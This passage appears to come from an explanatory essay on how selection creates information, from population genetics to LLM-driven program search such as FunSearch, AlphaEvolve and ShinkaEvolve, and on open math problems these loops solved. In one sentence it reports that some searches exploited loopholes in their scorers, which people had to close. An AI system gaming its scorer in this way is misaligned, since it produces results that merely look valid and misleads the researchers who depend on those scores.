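Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a limit that doesn't require fitness to be additive. They measure information as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes under selection and the distribution expected by chance. The outcome can be the state of the whole population, the genome of a random individual, or a trait. The amount of information in the genome is never greater than in the population, and the amount in the trait is never greater than in the genome,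 so a limit for the population covers all three.

In one generation, this information grows by at most

k × N × C.

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequal individuals' chances of reproducing are. If half the population reproduces, C is 1 bit. For 1,000 individuals, the maximum is then 1,000 bits per generation for asexual reproduction and 2,000 if selection acts on both parents, far above the speed limits of Kimura and Worden.

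Hledík and colleagues explain that those limits were stricter because they ignored chance. Suppose one individual in 100 carries a useful gene. Chance alone would spread the gene to everyone in one case out of 100. A breeder who lets only the carrier reproduce guarantees this outcome immediately. This gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, at a selection cost of 6.6, which is one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection only slightly raises the gene's chance of spreading, but it can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection gains less per unit because most of its cost goes toward making the gene spread faster, which adds no information to the final result.

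Sex at most doubles the ceiling, but in MacKay's model it raises the gain from about one digit to about 31, so most of its benefit must come from making better use of the available selection. Without sex, useful mutations in different families compete. When one family takes over, the useful mutations in the others disappear, along with whatever selection had achieved by favouring them. Recombination can combine useful mutations from different families in one genome.

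Simulations support this. A population of 40 with recombination and weak selection maintained 88 bits across 1,000 positions, less than a tenth of a bit per position. With 10,000 positions, populations with recombination maintained more information than those without it at any given cost of selection. Very strong selection removed most of this advantage because it left too little variety to recombine. Hledík and colleagues also note that, according to genetic studies, many traits depend on a large number of genes with small effects. This is closer to MacKay's assumption than Worden allows, at least for those traits.

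### What the mixing step contributes

Recombination uses only the parents and random numbers, so by the data processing inequality, the child can't contain more information about the target than the parents do together. If the parents are random guesses that nobody has scored, the child is also a random guess.

Scores change this. Suppose two guesses at the hidden string of 20 digits each match it in 15 positions and differ from each other in ten. Wherever they differ, exactly one of them is right. Since their scores are equal, each is right in five of those ten positions, so both are right in all ten positions where they agree. A child that takes five of the disputed digits from each parent keeps the ten digits they agree on and matches the hidden string in 15 positions on average. The table compares this method with two other ways of making the next guess.

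| Next guess | Chance of beating 15 | Maximum information in "better or not" | Average improvement if the loop keeps the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random guess | 0.6% | 0.05 bits | 0.007 digits |
| One parent with one random digit flipped | 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.25 digits |
| Child of both parents | 50% | 1 bit | 0.71 digits |

The child adds no information about the string, but testing it gives the loop more information. The loop also improves nearly three times as fast as it does with single flips.

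This advantage depends on how the loop uses its scores. A player who could work out everything an exact match count implies would learn about as much from a new random guess as from the child. A loop that only keeps the best candidate can't make those deductions. It gains information about the string only when a new candidate has a reasonable chance of winning, and mixing good candidates improves that chance.

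Recombination is also not the most efficient way to use a match count. With a population of 1,000, MacKay's model scores 2,000 children in each of 250 generations, or 500,000 in total. A loop that tested each digit separately, as in the 21-try method for the hidden string, would need only 10,001 scores. It could collect them all at once, because flipping a digit changes the count by the same amount whatever the other digits are. Recombination is much faster than mutation when a loop only ranks whole candidates, but it uses more scores than necessary when the loop can measure each digit's contribution.

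Even so, crossover, as recombination is called in evolutionary computation, can reduce the number of scores needed. Dirk Sudholt (2017) proved this for the match-counting score in *How Crossover Speeds up Building Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*. He compared genetic algorithms, which are search programs modelled on evolution, with and without crossover. With populations of moderate size, those that use crossover are at least twice as fast as the fastest ones that use only standard mutation, apart from small terms.

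Crossover helps because it can make use of mutations that repair one digit and break another. These mutations are common and leave the score the same, so a search that only mutates makes no progress from them. With crossover, the algorithm can keep the versions from before and after the mutation and mix them. They differ in two positions, and one child in four gets the right digit in both. A factor of two is far less than the difference in MacKay's model, partly because Sudholt counts the number of strings scored and MacKay counts generations.

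### Parts that depend on one another

All the gains so far depend on a digit that is good in one genome also being good in another. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) describe what happens when it isn't, using the NK model, in which researchers can set how strongly the positions in a genome interact. A population starts with one random genome and adopts single mutations that raise fitness, until no single change helps.

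Suppose the genome has 5 million positions, each with one of the four letters of DNA. If positions don't interact, about three quarters of them change, and the population ends with the best possible genome, which takes 10 million bits to specify. If every position affects every other, evolution stops after about ln(3L − 1) useful mutations, where L is the number of positions. For this genome, that is about 17 mutations, or one per 300,000 positions. The rest of the genome is still random, although changing any single letter in it would now do harm.

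The model has no recombination, but with interactions this strong, adding it wouldn't help. You can't predict one genome's fitness from another's, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, so a mixture of two good genomes that differ in many places is no better on average than a random genome.

Weaker interactions can also cause problems. Andrews and Salzberg (2004), in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, modify MacKay's model so that fitness depends on blocks of digits. A block of two is good if its digits are equal (00 or 11) and bad if they differ (01 or 10). This is like choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side works as long as everyone uses the same one.

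Suppose selection has made 90 per cent of the blocks good, half of them 00 and half 11. By Andrews and Salzberg's formula, mixing reduces the share of good blocks to 50 per cent, the same as in random genomes. The formula overstates the damage because it treats the two digits as coming from unrelated parents. When each child has two parents, half of its blocks come whole from one parent, and the share falls to 70 per cent. That is still a loss of 20 percentage points in one generation, whereas mixing in MacKay's original model caused no loss on average.

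The loss need not be permanent. If one of the two good forms becomes slightly more common by chance, selection increases the imbalance, at first by about 1 per cent per generation in a genome of 10,000 digits. Once nearly all individuals have the same form, mixing does little harm. Until then, random mixing breaks up good blocks. An operator that can identify which parts belong together, as a language model might when it combines two programs, could avoid some of that damage.

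## What have these loops found that was not known before?

Records on open problems are the best evidence that a language model does more than recall what it has read. It may have seen any result that was public when its developers collected the training data, but it can't have memorised one that nobody had found. Most of these records are in mathematics, where a program can check a candidate exactly. These checks add no outside facts, so the discoveries are consequences that nobody had worked out before.

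### FunSearch and cap sets

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes using FunSearch to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of n-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different strings have digits that add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For example, 01, 11 and 21 can't all be in the same cap set, because their first digits add up to 3 and so do their second digits. The strings that contain only 0s and 1s always form a cap set, because three such digits add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all equal. For n = 8, this gives a cap set of 256 out of 6,561 strings. Mathematicians know the size of the largest possible cap set only up to n = 6.

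The researchers wrote the scorer and a skeleton, the fixed part of the program. The skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority string that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. The generator writes only the short function that assigns the priorities. This function initially gives every string the same priority.

The generator was Codey, a Google model for writing code, and its weights stayed fixed. Each prompt contained two earlier priority functions, with the lower-scoring one first. FunSearch labelled them version 0 and version 1 and added the header of a version 2, whose body the model wrote. The model could combine ideas from the two functions, and the researchers found that two worked better than one. The scorer ran the completed program, discarded it if it failed or took too long, and otherwise put it in the archive.

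FunSearch divides its archive into islands, separate populations that start from the same program and develop independently. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. As a result, a stuck population doesn't hold up the others for long.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. It picks a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a temperature. A lower T favours high-scoring groups more strongly. T falls as programs accumulate and periodically resets, so the search alternates between exploring widely and concentrating on the best groups. Within the chosen group, shorter programs are more likely to enter the prompt.

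For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings, larger than any known before. The published results took about a million samples, and only 4 of 140 runs found a set of this size. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 25 per cent chance of finding one.

Anyone can verify the result with a short program. A set of 512 strings contains 130,816 pairs, and for each pair exactly one other string would complete a forbidden triple, so the program only has to check that this string is not in the set. The set as a whole was new, but some of its properties resemble those of the Hill cap, a known set of 112 strings for n = 6. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model made little use of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied, valid code with an occasional good idea.

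People played a larger part in a second result, about how fast the largest cap sets grow. For large n, their size is roughly C^n for some constant C. Mathematicians had proved that C is at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756. A first search raised the lower bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the winning program, they noticed that it treated certain groups of positions symmetrically. They then searched only for sets with that symmetry, a much smaller space, and raised the bound to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years, although most of the gap between the bounds remains.

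FunSearch also searched for rules for bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and must go into as few fixed-size bins as possible. A standard rule puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. On a simulated test with 100,000 items, this rule used 3.79 per cent more bins than the theoretical minimum, while the best rule from FunSearch used 0.03 per cent more. Many of the new rules use the fullest bin only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise choose one with more room to spare. This avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill.

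### AlphaEvolve and 4×4 matrices

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that their system needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and longer prompts than FunSearch, and can change hundreds of lines of code. In the published experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash made many quick proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro made fewer, better ones. Each edit consists of an exact passage from the current program and its replacement.

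AlphaEvolve's archive also uses islands. Its scorers can apply tests of increasing difficulty so that weak programs fail early. This saves computing time, since scoring one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing. A scorer can also return several measures at once, or use a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity.

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. It takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 49. Larger matrices can be split into blocks in the same way, and the saving grows with each level. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, which take five levels of splitting,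 AlphaEvolve's method needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by improving a program that searches for them. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard program that starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step until they describe a correct multiplication method. Each version's score depended on the fewest multiplications it reached and how many random starts reached that number. AlphaEvolve's changes over 15 rounds included adding random noise to the search, penalising numbers that were not close to whole or half numbers, and switching to a different optimiser.

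The language model probably did not recall this result, because a numerical search, not the model, produced the final numbers. The scorer rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number, so the result can be checked exactly. For 4×4 matrices, the check consists of 4,096 equations, and anyone with the published numbers can repeat it.

Novikov and colleagues presented the method as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the Maple algebra software, points out that Abraham Waksman needed only 46 multiplications in 1970, but his method works only when the order of multiplication doesn't matter and division by 2 is possible. A later version by Rosowski removes the divisions. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist, but these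 can't be applied to blocks, because blocks are themselves matrices and the order in which matrices are multiplied matters.

AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to find a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) mentions that a similar result had been announced earlier. Their *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) adds that the earlier method can't be written without complex numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits AlphaEvolve with the first such method for complex numbers. If the earlier announcement is correct, AlphaEvolve found a different solution with the same number of multiplications but was not the first. That would slightly weaken the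 evidence that the loop didn't simply recall its answer, though the way it found the numbers would still count against recall.

Mathematicians outside Google have also examined the result closely enough to build on it. The original method uses complex numbers, and one complex multiplication takes at least three ordinary ones, so it saved nothing in practice for matrices of ordinary numbers. Dumas and colleagues used a change of coordinates to turn it into an equivalent method that uses only fractions. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, which takes 63 multiplications where the previous best took 66. Their 2026 version of the 4×4 method also has smaller rounding errors.

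AlphaEvolve lowered the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent. Many of the improvements are small. In circle packing, the sum of the radii rose from 2.6340 to 2.6358, a gain of 0.07 per cent. In Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets of numbers, where lower is better, a bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. These are real records because the scorer can verify them, but a small numerical gain doesn't necessarily reflect a new idea.

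*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Such results therefore don't depend on Google's system, though matching a published result is weaker evidence of discovery than setting a new record.

### A study of 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports tests of AlphaEvolve by Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. The researchers included failures and problems they had tried only briefly, which makes the study more informative than a list of records. Some of the problems had already been solved, however, so no improvement was possible on those.

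AlphaEvolve usually ran in a setup called search mode, where each candidate is a program that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. One call to the language model can therefore start a conventional search through millions of constructions. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to do best early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments do best later. The final record often comes from several programs run in sequence, each improving on the last one's result.

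Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and the searches could be cheap. For one problem about the overlap of a function with shifted copies of itself, a small model beat the published bound for a few dollars. It needed about twice as many calls as a larger model, but the larger model cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On a harder problem, the small model did not find the most elaborate constructions.

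In generalizer mode, a candidate program has to work for problems of any size, and AlphaEvolve scores it on many sizes at once. This mode produced new Kakeya sets. Imagine a space whose coordinates are the remainders after division by a prime number p, so that three dimensions contain p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how few points are enough. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction with at most

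p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 101, this is 266,501 of the 1,030,301 points in the space. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and a remainder that grew at most in proportion to p, so the new construction refines only the smallest part of the formula.

A scorer can test such a construction for particular primes, but not for all of them. Georgiev and colleagues therefore asked Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, for a proof and a formula for the size of the set, and compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, they also used AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check, to confirm the whole argument. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand.

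The researchers also compared the four-dimensional construction with the literature. Apart from changes of variable, it was identical to a published one except on a three-dimensional part of the space, where the two were still fairly similar. The researchers had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve the publication, but it may have been in a model's training data. The matching parts may therefore have been recalled or rediscovered, and only the differences are clearly new.

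A related problem shows how much a short hint from people can help. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew of Nikodym sets that leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without help, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out far fewer, on the order of q log q. The researchers then told it that sets leaving out about q^(3/2) points exist, but not how to build them. It immediately found much better sets and eventually matched the known size.

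This hint contains no information in Shannon's sense, because the definition of a Nikodym set already implies that such sets exist, but it was valuable for a search with limited computing time. People had worked it out before the loop started, so it isn't one of the loop's discoveries.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a promising Nikodym set that was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers simplified the idea by hand, added a probabilistic argument, and obtained a better construction than both AlphaEvolve's and the best in the literature. Tao is publishing the proof in a separate paper.

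Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the instructions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. So a few hours may be enough to start a search, but not always to get a useful result. People also had to close loopholes in the scorers that some searches exploited.

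Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of standard ideas, but only in a combination nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. This fits the kind of gain computation can provide. The model may already contain the ideas but not the combination that works, which the loop finds by testing many combinations.

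None of these discoveries entered the weights of the models used in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover also train the model while it searches, and in Wang and colleagues' tests of ThetaEvolve, part of the gain entered the weights.

### Repeated attempts at Erdős problems

By 2026, language models were also solving open problems that require a proof, without a large archive of scored programs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from OpenAI's Astra model, including three on Erdős problems. It is hard to judge a model's ability from such announcements because companies rarely publish the number of failed attempts, the cost, or the amount of human help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set up a test to avoid these omissions.

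Thomas Bloom maintains a website that lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Erdős. He selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It got one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could use a computer algebra system and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access or human help.

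Each attempt is itself a loop in which the model can write part of a proof, run Lean, read the errors and revise. At the end, a program called Comparator checks the submission in isolation. It checks that the proof establishes exactly the stated conjecture, uses only Lean's standard axioms, and passes Lean's core checker in full. An accepted proof is therefore almost certainly valid.

The remaining risk is that the Lean statement differs from the problem mathematicians had in mind. An open library already contained statements for 50 of the conjectures. AI systems translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may remain and says further expert review was under way.

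A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The test initially calculated Astra's spending at an older model's prices, which were about half of Astra's, so each attempt could cost almost twice the intended amount. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the result by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a third solution that had cost $405.

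They also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are almost bipartite | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
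| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates in graph theory | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, from 1931, is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different sum. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is only 7. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best sets known before, the largest number was about 0.22 times 2^n. Astra proved that this fraction can be made as small as one likes if n is large enough. Its proof uses a sequence of matrices to construct the sets but doesn't determine how large n has to be.

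These were open problems, so the model couldn't have memorised a solution. The repeated solutions also suggest that it wasn't reproducing a single stored argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 use three different arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also use three. But they caution that a solution to an open problem may combine known techniques, and that experts need time to decide how much of it is new.

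An earlier project shows why such results need careful counting. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, and the system unambiguously solved only four of those problems. Some of the others had several parts or wording that allowed more than one reading.

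Epoch AI puts the cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved, compared with roughly $10,000 for each of the two in the main test. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, about three each, and solved none of them. It may still be able to solve some of them, because a model with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time.

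Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide some successes. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about points at unit distance. The written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

Within two months, by 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 open problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Unlike the main test, this count includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI and on any budget, so it doesn't measure any one model's success rate.

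## Which part of the search produces the gains?

AlphaEvolve and similar systems choose parents by score, show the model several earlier programs, keep separate populations of programs, called islands, and work from instructions that people wrote. We can't tell from a record set by the whole system which of these parts were necessary. Researchers try to find out by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part and running the search again.

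### Sampling without selection

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares a full evolutionary system with two much simpler methods. The full system is ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program from Sakana AI (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). It has islands, an archive and a rule for choosing parents based on their scores.

The simplest method, independent sampling, gives the model the same prompt every time, so no program influences any other. Sequential sampling produces programs in generations of 20 and samples the first generation independently. For later generations, it picks three programs at random, regardless of score, from those in the previous generation that ran without errors, and adds them and their scores to the prompt. After ten generations, it starts over without any earlier programs.

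The researchers tested three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method $20 of model calls per problem. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with minimal hints. For ShinkaEvolve, $20 covered 500 to 800 rounds. The table gives each method's best result, with AlphaEvolve's for reference.

| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
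|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's overlap problem | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
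| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems (two wins and two ties), and sequential sampling did so on six (four wins and two ties). Both of these simple methods can run many programs at once, so they took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

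At this budget, choosing parents by score brought no clear advantage on most of these problems. But both simple methods still use scores, because they return their highest-scoring program, and picking one of 1,200 programs conveys up to 10 bits. Sequential sampling also discards programs that fail and gives the model the scores of the other three, so the model can build on the best one.

Selection can also happen inside the programs. In circle packing, each program had five minutes to run and could call a function that checks whether a packing is valid. A program could therefore try thousands of packings and return the best, so selection among packings remained even when Gideoni and colleagues removed selection among programs.

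The two simple methods differ mainly in whether the model sees earlier programs, so comparing them gives some evidence about recombination. Sequential sampling did better than independent sampling on four problems, worse on two and equally well on three. This slight advantage may not come from recombination. With three programs in the prompt, the model can combine their ideas, but it can also repair just one or try something that none of them does.

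Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so luck could explain some of the closer results. The systems also differ in more than selection. ShinkaEvolve often edits part of a program, while the simple methods write a new one, and it sends some requests to cheaper models.

The $20 budget is a larger concern. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that all the methods would reach the same ceiling with enough money. They cite a later finding by Tsoukalas and colleagues that, at hundreds of dollars per experiment, a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems. But on the second autocorrelation inequality, *CodeEvolve* lists a newer AlphaEvolve result of 0.961, far above anything in the table. Three methods that score between 0.87 and 0.90 for $20 may still reach different scores with a larger budget.

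### The way people state the problem

People decide what a candidate looks like and how to score it before the loop starts. Gideoni and colleagues used the uncertainty inequality to test how much these choices matter. The inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform (a description of the same function as a mixture of waves). For each, we measure the distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. Under certain conditions, the product of the two distances can't be arbitrarily small, and mathematicians want to know how small it can get. Any function that meets the conditions gives an upper bound on the smallest possible product.

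Earlier work had built the function from four Hermite polynomials, which left only a few coefficients to choose. With this formulation, AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the comparison all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. For the same $20, all three methods found a bound of 0.3482. By these rounded figures, changing the formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the earlier search had.

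Narrowing the set of candidates had the opposite effect. When the researchers limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

Scores can only distinguish between candidates that the formulation allows. If the best function with four terms gives 0.3521, a loop restricted to four terms can't get below that, however many candidates it scores. The change to eight terms brought in no outside facts, because the definition of the problem already implies that more terms can do at least as well. But people supplied this useful consequence, as they did the hint about Nikodym sets, and none of the three methods could have changed the number of terms itself.

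Hints in the prompt are another human contribution. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known sum as 2.635, suggests circles of different sizes, and recommends particular optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its own published record in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three runs with a minimal prompt. This is weak evidence that the hints helped, because if the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three runs with hints would be among the successes one time in five.

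The same hints lowered the simple methods' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct errors typical of their own system. But in an earlier version of the study, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's record within 1,000 samples when the researchers gave the model a function that computes the largest possible radii for any set of centres. Comparing two systems therefore reveals little about their search methods if each uses its own prompt.

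### Evidence for choosing parents

Lange and colleagues had tested ShinkaEvolve's parts themselves, on the 26-circle problem, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared three ways of choosing a parent: always using the original program, always using the best program so far, and ShinkaEvolve's rule, which draws parents at random with a weight for each program.

The weight is the product of two factors. One rises from 0 to 1 with the program's score and equals 0.5 at the median score. The other is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of children the program has. After nine children, even the best program has a weight of at most 0.1, while a median program with no children has a weight of 0.5. The search therefore moves on from a successful program to others after a while.

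Always using the original program gave the worst results. Always using the best one worked well at first but soon stopped improving, while the weighted rule kept improving and finished with the best results. This agrees with the population genetics, where very strong selection uses up the variety that later progress depends on.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection. One of the three rules always returns to the original program, which removes selection but also keeps the search from building on earlier work. The other two rules both use scores. A test of selection would need a search that builds on earlier programs but picks them at random, which the experiment didn't include.

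Lange and colleagues also tested a filter against near-copies. An embedding model turns each new program into a list of numbers, which ShinkaEvolve compares with the lists for other programs on the same island. Rejecting programs with a similarity above 0.95 improved the results substantially, but also asking a language model whether the program was new added little. The filter's benefit makes sense because the score of a near-copy is easy to predict, so evaluating it gives the loop almost no new information.

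These results conflict less with those of Gideoni and colleagues than they may seem to. Circle packing is one of the problems where ShinkaEvolve beat both simple methods, but its lead over sequential sampling was only 0.00008, and sequential sampling caught up when the budget exceeded $20.

### Language models as crossover operators

Traditional crossover cuts two genomes and joins the pieces. This rarely works for programs, because half of one program joined to half of another usually doesn't run. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues proposed having a language model do the mixing. They listed several parents in a prompt, and the model's continuation of the series became the child. This method needs no rules for cutting and joining. They tried it on binary strings, sentences, equations, image prompts and Python code.

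Later systems explicitly prompt the model to combine programs. ShinkaEvolve has a crossover step that prompts the model to combine the parent with a second program from the archive. CodeEvolve shows the model two or three "inspiration" programs alongside the parent, and the model edits the parent to incorporate their ideas.

CodeEvolve tested this step on packing 32 circles, using an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and three runs for each version of the system. A version that showed the parent's ancestors but no inspirations scored below AlphaEvolve's result of 2.93794, while a version with two or three inspirations and no ancestors beat it. The full system, with both, needed the fewest evaluations and reached 2.93957.

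This is the most direct evidence that mixing helps, because the score influences the choice of programs in both versions. The versions differ mainly in whether the additional programs are the parent's ancestors, which have much in common with it, or other programs that may contain something new.

Other parts of CodeEvolve mattered too. A plain evolutionary loop without its special steps didn't reach AlphaEvolve's result for 32 circles, and for 26 circles it needed more than twice as many evaluations to do as well as the full system. Migration between islands helped little unless each island exchanged programs with two neighbours. When every island exchanged programs with all the others, the average result was only slightly better than with no exchange. The developers think too much migration reduces diversity.

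All these comparisons depend on very small differences. CodeEvolve's best result is 0.06 per cent above AlphaEvolve's, and one of the three full-system runs the paper lists individually fell short of AlphaEvolve. With only three runs per version, a version's failure to beat AlphaEvolve is weak evidence that it can't.

Results for whole systems also depend on the model. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, ShinkaEvolve's best packing of 26 circles in three runs scored 2.616, well below the 2.636 it reached with other models. A ranking of systems tested with one model may therefore not hold with another.

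### What changes during a search

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines the intermediate steps of the search, whereas ablations compare final scores. Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on six mathematical problems and ten programming contests. Each run had 100 rounds, and the runs together produced more than 10,000 programs.

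A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common was changing a number, such as the cooling rate in simulated annealing, a search method that accepts worse solutions less often as it runs. The edits most likely to raise the score were of other types. The researchers measured this with odds ratios, where 1 means that a type of edit raises the score as often as the others do.

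| Type of edit | Odds ratio for a higher score | Number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an external library | 3.58 | 104 |
| Making the same computation faster | 1.61 | 464 |
| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1.55 | 1,075 |

If 20 per cent of other edits raised the score, an odds ratio of 3.58 would mean that 47 per cent of library edits did, and a ratio of 1.55 would mean that 28 per cent of algorithm changes did.

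The figure for libraries is the least certain. It comes from only 104 edits, and libraries were the only edit type for which the model's labels did not match a person's well enough to pass the check. Most edits also had more than one label. One edit, for example, imported a numerical optimisation library and replaced the program's whole algorithm in the same step. If the figure is roughly right, some of the largest gains came from software that people had already written and the model knew how to use. In the example, the search found that the library helped with the problem, but the optimisation method in the library already existed.

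The best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests. In MacKay's model, the advantage of recombination builds up over hundreds of generations, so it can't explain progress in so few steps. A language model may still make a large advance in a single edit by combining two programs. The edit counts wouldn't reveal this, because they include only each program's line of parents and leave out the other programs in the prompt.

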